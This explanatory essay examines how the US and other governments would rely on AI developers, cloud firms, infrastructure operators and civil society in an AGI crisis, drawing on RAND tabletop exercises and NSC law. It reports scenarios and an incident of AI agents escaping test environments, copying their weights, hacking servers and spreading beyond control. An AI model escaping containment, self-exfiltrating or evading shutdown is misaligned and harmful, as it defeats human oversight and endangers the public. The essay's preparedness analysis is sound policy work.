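# The role of companies and civil society in responding to an AGI national security crisis

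## What is an AGI national security scenario?

An AGI national security scenario is a real or imagined crisis in which very capable artificial intelligence threatens a country's security and its government must respond quickly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The crisis might be a cyberattack by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a virus designed with an AI model's help, or a company's announcement that it has built AGI. In the United States, the President would decide how to respond, with advice from the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials that prepares national security decisions.

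People outside that committee hold much of the information it would need and many of the means of acting on it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and hold their weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. Other relevant businesses include cloud companies that rent out computing power, operators of power, water and telephone networks, insurers, and large firms that use AI in their daily work. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as research non-profits, unions, professional bodies, charities, religious groups and campaigns. Government AI institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test advanced models, but they are public bodies and so count as part of government.

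In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) give three reasons to look beyond the state: private firms do most of the frontier research and deployment, the technology moves faster than regulation, and AI's effects occur largely in places that no government directly controls. RAND, the American non-profit research organisation that published their report, has also produced much of the evidence on how officials might handle an AGI national security crisis.

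### A term without an agreed meaning

Researchers define AGI in different ways, so a system may count as AGI under one definition but not another. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) mentions two approaches. One asks whether an AI could perform every intellectual task a person can, at a human level or better. The other considers how quickly such an AI could reach superhuman ability. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) uses a looser definition, human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". A model that could not manage a long project without help, but wrote better software than almost any programmer and did well at law and chemistry, might meet the looser definition and would certainly fail the one that requires every intellectual task.

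People might not recognise AGI when it arrives. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". RAND's researchers have therefore tried to set aside the dispute over definitions and study consequences instead, which is sensible for research but harder to do in a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, gave players a scenario in which China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months and an American company then claimed to have already reached it. How much time the players thought they had depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed it would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's normal procedures. How officials define AGI can therefore determine how far they are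 willing to go, and in this scenario the claim that starts the dispute comes from a company that wants the government's support.

"National security" is also a broad term. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a Canadian workshop, uses it to cover a country's citizens, economy and institutions, as well as crime, food and energy. Under a definition this broad, a bank or a hospital network may be at the center of a national security crisis.

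### Five problems for a government

Mitre gave his account to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. They named five problems:

1. AGI might give whoever gets it first a "wonder weapon", for example a cyber strike so complete that the victim could not strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the countries whose armed forces adopt it best, whether or not they had it first.
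3. It might coach people with no expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as destructive malware.
4. It might become an actor in its own right, pursuing aims that its designers never intended, up to the point of loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.
5. The race to build it might bring on a conflict, because governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, whether or not they are right.

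Mitre also warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his views by the research firm NSI. For example, a government that speeds up its own programme because it fears a rival's wonder weapon gives the rival a reason to strike early.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. In this example, the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace may have changed overnight without anyone launching an attack, and the government has learned of it from a company's announcement.

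### Why plan for crises?

Smith and colleagues, including Predd, restate a practical conclusion that Predd drew from this uncertainty in an earlier working paper. The effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take, so the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policy made in advance. It will more probably make policy in response to crises and particular incidents. It can prepare through contingency planning, which means deciding what it would want to do in a range of possible crises and what it would need in order to do it.

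Chorev and Predd (2025) support this kind of planning with historical cases in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001; Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back; Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow, and Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, they argue, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but failed to plan for the hardest form these might take. The cases show that events overturn agendas, but they are weaker evidence that planning would have helped, because we can't observe how the same events would have gone with a better plan. There is little direct evidence that such planning helps. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo on the web forum LessWrong, reports that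 some people said it helped them respond to an AI incident in 2026, but this is second-hand.

Predd's argument is also consistent with making rules early. A plan that assumes a company will hand over its test results within hours needs a law or an agreement that already obliges the company to do so. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends combining contingency plans with standing measures, such as better protection for whistleblowers and a stronger flow of information from developers to government. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for a European preparedness plan and urges haste because AGI may be near. RAND's own *Planning and Preparedness* reports as a common finding that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes.

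### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

RAND runs tabletop exercises to find out what such plans should contain. In these discussion-based rehearsals, participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. In the version Smith and colleagues describe, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee and need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, diplomacy and technical weaknesses are much as they are today unless told otherwise.

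The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times beginning in spring 2025, illustrates the two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a massive cyberattack against driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. The players ask questions, debate the courses of action their staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the President. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The players advise the President again, and the facilitator asks them to judge their earlier choices given what they now know. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the disaster to what someone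 could have done to prevent or soften it.

Notetakers record the discussion under three headings. "Key issues" are the judgements that the advice depends on. The obvious one here is who launched the attack, because the players thought an attack by China would call for military measures against China, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for China's help. "Capabilities" are things the players wished they had, such as a way to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting them all down. "Playbooks" are plans that officials would need to write and test beforehand. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish the findings that recur.

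The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players: seven current or former principals (the most senior officials), ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The results are informed opinion about what a cabinet would want, and a real cabinet facing real casualties might behave quite differently. Rich Girven of RAND acknowledges this and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Donors known to be concerned about AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, partly funded the work. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

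The series has grown quickly. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single later scenario, Viral Uplift, was run ten times with 119 participants. In that scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. By August 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gave the total only as "hundreds".

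*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played their national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals misuse a model whose developer the state has publicly funded. A rival then releases an equally capable open-weight model, which it cannot recall because the weights are published. Any leverage the government had over the first company is then of little use.

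Scenario exercises of this kind predate concerns about AGI. RAND used its "The Day After…" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying them to attacks on computer networks in 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the conflict spread to American information systems. Representatives of the telecommunications and information-systems industries played alongside senior national security officials because the commercial sector was building nearly all of the country's information infrastructure. Designers of later exercises could give almost the same reason for including companies. Participants widely agreed that the White House needed a single office to lead the response, and the report recommended that this office coordinate closely with industry.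 By contrast, the four runs of Robot Insurgency drew on officials and on analysts from research organisations, although companies would have owned most of the machines involved.

### A Canadian alternative

On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. The organisers prepared five scenarios for the world in 2030, instead of asking participants to advise a president within the hour. The scenarios varied in how capable AI had become, how reliably people could control it and how many actors had it. In the mildest, AI progress stalled. In the others, AI short of AGI left society exposed to misuse and disruption, rival powers each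 held a controllable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a single power held one, or a superintelligence escaped human control.

The workshop took a longer view, and one recommendation that Cass-Beggs and da Mota record from it is that no one should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the risk tolerable. This rule would be set in advance, whereas Predd's reasoning relies on governments learning through crises. That reliance is the part of the reasoning most open to challenge, because an uncontrollable superintelligence might leave a government unable to learn.

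### A first real case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment with restricted internet access and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident resembled the opening of Robot Insurgency on a far smaller scale. According to the commentary *The Thought*, the attack was sophisticated enough that many experts first suspected a foreign government, and OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to trace it to an AI system. The players in RAND's exercise had also been unsure who was attacking them.

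## What does a government need from companies in such a crisis?

A government facing a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency would depend on companies for four things. It would need information about what a model can do and has done, and experts who can interpret that information within hours. It would need action from whoever controls the AI systems' model weights, computing power, customer accounts, software updates and shutdown switches. Finally, it would need help from the owners of the networks under attack, who can see what is happening inside them and decide what to disconnect.

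Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. A government that hires excellent AI researchers still cannot switch off a model running on a company's servers, and one with the legal right to order a shutdown may not learn in time that it should.

### Information

A developer usually learns what its model can do before any government does. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had cyber capabilities that the company judged too dangerous for public release. The White House was considering several kinds of executive action when Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos* that this disclosure had strengthened the case for acting. Officials may have known more privately, but much of the public case rested on what one company had chosen to reveal.

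Such disclosures can come late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on what its systems could do. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The delay is only weak evidence of how a company would behave in a crisis, because publishing a document is a different task from answering an urgent call from the White House.

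Officials would have more reason to doubt the company if it wanted something from them. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which was run six times, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support. According to Predd and colleagues, the players had to judge whether this claim and China's 12-month timetable were technically credible. They wanted the government to be able to follow frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for dealing with the companies that build it. Girven described the players as experienced policymakers who still struggled with the mix of technical and geopolitical uncertainty.

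The players often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies, and they saw opportunities to give those companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. If officials believed a company's false claim about its model, they might open secret files to a firm that had only done well on a benchmark, but if they dismissed a true claim, they might lose months of preparation time. The company knows the most about its own model, but it also gains the most if officials believe the claim.

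Officials in the German, Dutch and French sessions faced a similar problem because they had no trustworthy way to test the risks of FlowGPT, the fictional state-funded model that criminals were misusing. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials had to rely on what the developer chose to share, including risk assessments that might be biased in its favour. The government had a conflict of interest too. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset, so a cabinet might prefer to believe reassuring news.

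The officials also lacked information about their own countries, a problem that a more candid developer would not have solved. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

Even a developer that reports honestly and promptly would see only part of an attack. A white paper on AI and cyberattacks from the Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings together governments, companies and civil society, describes each group's view of such attacks as fragmented. A developer may be able to read the instructions a user gave its model, a cloud company may know which machines that user rented, and the victim knows what stopped working. The Forum argues that the most important gap is in evidence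 of actual misuse, because most work over the past three years has gone into assessing models before release. The players in Robot Insurgency also met this problem. Smith and colleagues note that the US government would have limited means of watching the rogue agents and would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks.

### Expertise

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Private companies have led the development of modern AI, and they employ most of the people who best understand how the models work. By contrast, government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, a Pentagon agency.

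The balance of AI resources between government and companies has become uneven. Egan and colleagues reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI development and infrastructure in 2025. American private investment in AI had reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. The United States had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and the private sector owned almost 94 percent of that, or about 70 percent of the world total.

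The same four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, because capital spending also covers buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI. Both are also indirect evidence of expertise, since most of the money buys chips and data centres.

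The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently called CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The four companies plan to spend $10 million roughly every seven minutes in 2026. A testing centre does not need to build data centres, but it does need to hire people whom those companies also want.

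The players in Robot Insurgency ran into this shortage when they wanted to study the attackers. They asked for a way to analyse an AI model very quickly, so that officials could work out who had made it, whether the attack was an accident, how dangerous the agents were and what might stop them. Some wanted to capture a copy and examine it. In the second turn, when the agents were spreading without communicating, players also wanted to understand what the agents were trying to achieve. Many pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, so this capability might require a partnership with AI companies. They were unsure what form it should take, and some suggested the government build its own capability.

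Senator Mike Rounds drew a similar conclusion in March 2025 after a closed meeting with US Cyber Command and other defence bodies. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as telling a Senate hearing that the Pentagon "needs capable partners outside" its walls. He was referring to staying ahead of foreign adversaries in cyberspace, but responding to a rogue AI would require many of the same skills.

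Companies need some government expertise in return. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to assess whether its models create nuclear risks. A developer can find out what its model will answer, but only someone with access to weapons secrets can recognise which answers are dangerous. The division of knowledge is less clear in biology. Egan and colleagues describe how Microsoft researchers showed in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, some of which were still incomplete at the start of November.

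How much a government needs AI developers also depends on the crisis. Shenk and colleagues report that players facing the pandemic in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Hospitals and laboratories would do much of that work. The players also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them, and whether AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it. They would have needed the developers' knowledge to settle those questions, but it would not have helped them locate the virus.

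### Control of models and machines

A developer that keeps its weights private can suspend a customer's account, change how its model responds, or withdraw the model. Cloud companies can stop the machines they rent out. Officials can demand these steps, but they usually need the companies to carry them out. For example, in 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

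In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down the machines that the attackers might have infected. They doubted that the United States could do this on a large scale and expected such emergency measures to cause serious economic and social harm, so they asked for targeted shutdowns of the riskiest systems. To do this at short notice, officials would have to know which systems were in use across the country and be able to reach the companies that made, sold and operated them. Many of the machines might be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad.

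Shutdown switches appealed to the players at first, but they saw problems once they considered how the switches would work. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an attacker who had compromised the software could make it ignore an instruction to stop. Two groups that worked backwards from the disaster raised concerns about security and civil rights, and asked whether the government could realistically work with so many manufacturers. A switch that lets officials stop every delivery robot in a city would also attract hackers.

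The European sessions considered an open-weight rival to FlowGPT that had few safety restrictions. No one could shut it down, because anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it whatever its developer said. Officials could still try to harden vulnerable systems and share intelligence with allies, but the help they had wanted from FlowGPT's developer would no longer contain the threat. Cooperation with companies can therefore come too late, and the deadline may depend on when a competitor publishes its weights.

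### Ownership of the networks

Players in Robot Insurgency did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general for them to work out which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them safely. The operator of a water system is more likely to know which pumps can run by hand and which customers would lose supply.

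The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, in case the agents had damaged the originals beyond easy repair. A government can encourage or pay for these backups, but banks, food distributors and hospitals would have to switch to them during the crisis. One group noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might be unable to contact companies or trust the messages they received. The group asked for a secure means of communication that did not rely on the ordinary networks. Two groups disagreed about what civilians should do.

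An AI company may own the network under attack. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a June 2024 exercise, the first joint simulation of its kind, in which federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms simulated a cyberattack on a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that an attack on a system that uses AI would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack. In such a case the government would want the developer to defend itself, explain what its model was doing and help other victims at the same time, possibly with the same few engineers.

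### The first day of a loss-of-control incident

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran an exercise about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, the players had only ambiguous intelligence at first. They later saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI.

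A simpler hypothetical case makes the division of labour easier to see. Suppose an American developer discovers that an agent has escaped from a test and copied its own weights. The agent is now running on rented servers in two countries and breaking into the networks of regional power companies. Most of the actions in the table correspond to requests by players in Robot Insurgency. The other two columns are inferences from who owns and operates each system.

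| What officials want | Who can carry it out | What government could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the agent has done since it escaped | The developer, cloud companies and power companies, using their own records | Search federal networks and use foreign intelligence |
| Confirm which model the agent is running on | The developer, by comparing the agent with its own models | Trace the attack as it would any other, and compare the agent with models it has already tested |
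| Judge what the agent could do next | The developer's researchers and outside testers who know the model | Consult earlier test results, which may describe an older version |
| Stop copies on the developer's machines | The developer | Order the developer to act, or cut off the site by force |
| Stop copies on rented servers | Cloud companies, some of them abroad | Ask foreign governments for help, or attack the servers |
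| Disconnect the power companies' infected equipment | The power companies, with help from the equipment's makers | Disconnect federal systems |
| Close the weakness that the agent is exploiting | The software's maker writes an update and each network owner installs it | Update federal systems and publish a warning |
| Keep essential services running | Power companies and hospitals, using backups and manual controls | Send generators, fuel and troops |
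| Warn the public, coordinate with other countries and deter hostile states | The government, with technical details from companies | Nearly all of it |

The government can act most independently in diplomacy, deterrence and public communication, and on its own computers. It can also use force, but bombing or hacking a data centre may destroy evidence and interrupt unrelated services. A legal order would give the government more power in several rows of the table, though an engineer at the company would still have to carry out the order.

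In the first few hours, a government would depend heavily on the developer to raise the alarm promptly. Until it did, officials might see only a series of break-ins at power companies and suspect a foreign state. The players in Robot Insurgency thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while also seeking its help against a rogue AI, so officials who wrongly blamed China could lose a partner they needed.

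### What exercises cannot show

RAND's exercises are useful for finding out what officials would ask for, but they are much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go. Robot Insurgency had only four runs, and the groups were quite different. One had only current or former officials, 11 in all, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups could come from the players, the wording or chance.

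The organisers first invited officials whose offices had dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had expressed interest in AI, and others whom invitees or RAND experts recommended. People chosen this way may know more about an AI crisis than the average cabinet secretary, and may take it more seriously.

The scenarios also assume answers to many disputed questions. Players who accept that rogue agents could be taking over factories within about a week will want shutdown switches and backup systems. Someone who doubts that AI agents could do this has no reason to change their mind just because 50 people responded sensibly to the premise. Notetakers were also listening for capabilities that the players lacked, so it is unsurprising that they produced a list of them.

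The players' belief that they needed companies is plausible, but the exercise did not test whether companies would help. Nobody in the groups described played someone running an AI developer, consulting its lawyers and deciding what to tell the White House. The players also did not find out whether the capabilities they asked for would have improved the outcome. Smith and colleagues plan to examine this in future runs, for example by giving players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly.

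The need for technical knowledge inside government is one of the better-supported findings, because it came up in several scenarios. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to verify a company's claims, those in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyse a model quickly, and officials in the European sessions wanted to assess risks without relying on the developer. However, all three series used RAND's "Day After" format, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different organisations had reached it by different methods.

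### Do governments already have enough capability?

Governments may be less helpless than these exercises imply. Intelligence agencies employ skilled hackers, hold secrets that no company has, and have spent decades tracing cyberattacks. They are also gaining access to the models. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. Under the text in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides when a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. This early access is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight,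 which includes a classified process for measuring what models can do.

In a second directive, signed three days later, the president told national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. An agency that had its own specialists and had already studied a model might understand an incident without waiting for the developer to explain it. The sceptic may well be right that officials would be reasonably well informed about cyberattacks by a model that the government has tested.

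The arrangement has large gaps, however. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme. The agency still wants access to all models, so it presumably does not have it yet. The Congressional Research Service points out that the programme could miss important systems if developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The definition also depends on cyber capability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might fall outside it. A 30-day review before release would not necessarily cover a model that escaped while its developer was still testing it.

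Models can also change after an institute has examined them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the UK's AI Security Institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and that a later version was substantially stronger. An official who relied on the first results during an incident would have underestimated the model.

CAISSI's difficulties go beyond its budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments, which led to questions from Congress in August. It may still be testing, but outsiders have less evidence for judging its work. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally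 to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think closer ties to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support. A larger centre could make the government less dependent on companies for information and expertise, but it would also gather more secrets in one place. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models held in federal systems could attract attackers.

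More money for testing would help much less with control and ownership. Even the best-funded institute in the world would still have to ask a cloud company to stop a server and a power company to isolate a substation. Many governments would have to make some of those requests abroad. Egan and colleagues report that European organisations produced just under a fifth of the world's notable AI models in 2021 and 5.2 percent in 2024. The German or Dutch government might find that the people it most needed to reach worked for an American company that was already talking to the US government.

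## Why do companies and civil society have no seat where the decision is made?

Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players recommended measures that would need large-scale help from companies, foreign governments and civil society. None of these groups would have a seat at the meeting where the measures were chosen. The law keeps outsiders off the most senior council, and secrecy, conflicts of interest and haste make officials reluctant to invite them to the other councils.

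### Who decides

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the President and bring domestic, foreign and military policy together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title names seven members and lets the President add "such other officers of the United States Government" as he chooses. The head of an AI company or a charity is not an officer of the government, so the President would have to give that person a government post before adding them to the council.

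A presidential memorandum establishes the Principals Committee, which the President does not chair. President Trump set the committee's current form on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), and he or a successor could change it without Congress's approval.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| NSC members named in law | The President; the Vice President; the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury; the Director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy |
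| NSC members Trump added | The Attorney General; the Secretary of the Interior; the White House Chief of Staff; the National Security Advisor |
| Regular attendees of the Principals Committee, without a vote | The Director of National Intelligence; the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the CIA Director; the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor; the Vice President's national security adviser; the NSC's Executive Secretary |
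| Standing invitees to the Principals Committee, without a vote | Four White House policy and legal aides |

The memorandum contains no fixed list of the committee's voting members. The National Security Advisor chairs the meeting and chooses who attends, considering their relevance to the subject and the need for secrecy. Marco Rubio formally took that post in September 2026 while remaining Secretary of State (Curtis, 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*), so he both represents the State Department and chooses the other attendees. On homeland security matters, the Homeland Security Advisor chairs the meeting and has the same discretion.

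Even among the officials, nobody is guaranteed a seat for their AI expertise. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the government's AI testing centre, has no permanent seat. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but attends without a vote.

An executive with a vote could stop the committee from settling a question about their own company. The committee can settle questions that do not need the President's attention, but only if every voting attendee supports the same option or abstains. If one formally objects, the question goes up to the NSC. The largest decisions in a crisis would reach the President anyway, so the power to block would matter most for smaller ones, such as which data centre to isolate first.

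The British government's emergency meeting, COBR (named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), has no fixed membership. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it and can invite people from outside central government, such as police chiefs, mayors or scientists. An AI developer's chief scientist could be invited in the same way, but ministers would still make the decision and answer to Parliament for it.

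American law contains a similar opening. The U.S. Code's *National Homeland Security Council* lets the President designate "such other individuals" as members of the Homeland Security Council, which Congress created in 2002, and the clause does not say they must be officers. Trump's memorandum has the NSC meet as the Homeland Security Council on agreed domestic topics, and an attack on American water and power supplies would be an obvious one. On a plain reading, the President could designate an AI executive as a member for such a meeting, but his memorandum adds only officials.

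### What keeps outsiders out

Restricting the decision to officials protects the public's ability to hold someone responsible. Members of the committee use powers that the Constitution or Congress gave their offices. The President can dismiss them, and Congress can question most of them and cut their budgets. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, and a charity's director answers to trustees and donors. If the committee ordered a shutdown that left hospitals without power, voters could punish the President's party but not a company that had argued for the shutdown. This accountability is incomplete because the National Security Advisor and the White House Chief of Staff take office without a Senate vote and answer only to the President.

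Secrecy is a second obstacle. To see classified information, a person normally needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a reason to know the particular secret. These rules protect sources. For example, a briefing on whether China had launched the attack in Robot Insurgency might reveal which Chinese networks American spies had broken into. Clearances can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who are generally ineligible. Applicants also need a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor them, and civil society organizations such as unions and campaign groups rarely have such a sponsor.

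In some emergencies, however, officials can share secrets with people who have no clearance. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets an agency head do this when it is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials could use that exception to tell an engineer at an AI developer what they knew about an attack, but they would need to know which engineer to call and to trust that person with the information.

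Conflict-of-interest law applies once an outsider becomes a government employee, even temporarily. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of an organisation they work for. An executive on loan to the White House might be free to discuss broad policy on AI and the economy, but could not take part in deciding whether to suspend their own company's model. Officials can waive the rule in some cases, for example if they judge the financial interest too small to affect the person's work.

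The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when the government sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice. Such a group needs a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints, public notice of its meetings and published records, though officials can close a meeting that deals with secrets. Congress wanted to stop industries from capturing policy in private. But the act does not cover an official who asks individuals for their own opinions. Officials in a hurry therefore have a reason to call five AI executives separately instead of forming a standing panel, which would probably need a charter and some members with other views.

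Time pressure is also a barrier. Each additional person needs briefing, may need vetting, and could leak information. A small meeting leaves more time to decide, but that matters less if officials spend the time guessing at something an outsider could have told them.

### Access without a seat

Technology executives already reach leaders by other routes. On September 29, 2026, they had lunch at the White House, and representatives of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the end of the meeting. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories. Six days earlier, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the United Nations Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The council's rules let it invite people who can supply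 useful information, but only its 15 member states vote.

Administration officials met the six companies again on December 3 and discussed a national security issue. AI companies had made discoveries relevant to cryptography, the codes that protect bank transfers and state secrets. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said that the officials and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but companies without a seat on the NSC were helping to present an official judgement about their own industry's discoveries.

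Some people from industry join the government for a time. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House's AI czar as a "special government employee", someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. He left when that term ran out, El Cronista reports. The conflict-of-interest law applied to him while he served, but in 2025 the White House gave him waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI policy despite his investments. Others take permanent posts. Scott Kupor, who is on the Super Intelligence Force as director of the government's personnel office, was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

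Advisory councils offer executives a more formal route. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March, with Sacks as one of two co-chairs. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher. The physics institute AIP called the membership a striking departure from the councils of the previous four administrations. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments, so the balance may change.

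Marc Andreessen, Kupor's former colleague and another PCAST member, also joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on strategy. His firm invests in several companies with Pentagon contracts. Truthout's *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board*, a critical account, reports that at least eight of the board's 15 members have close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. It acknowledges that earlier boards had similar problems, with nine of 30 members tied to government contractors in 2003.

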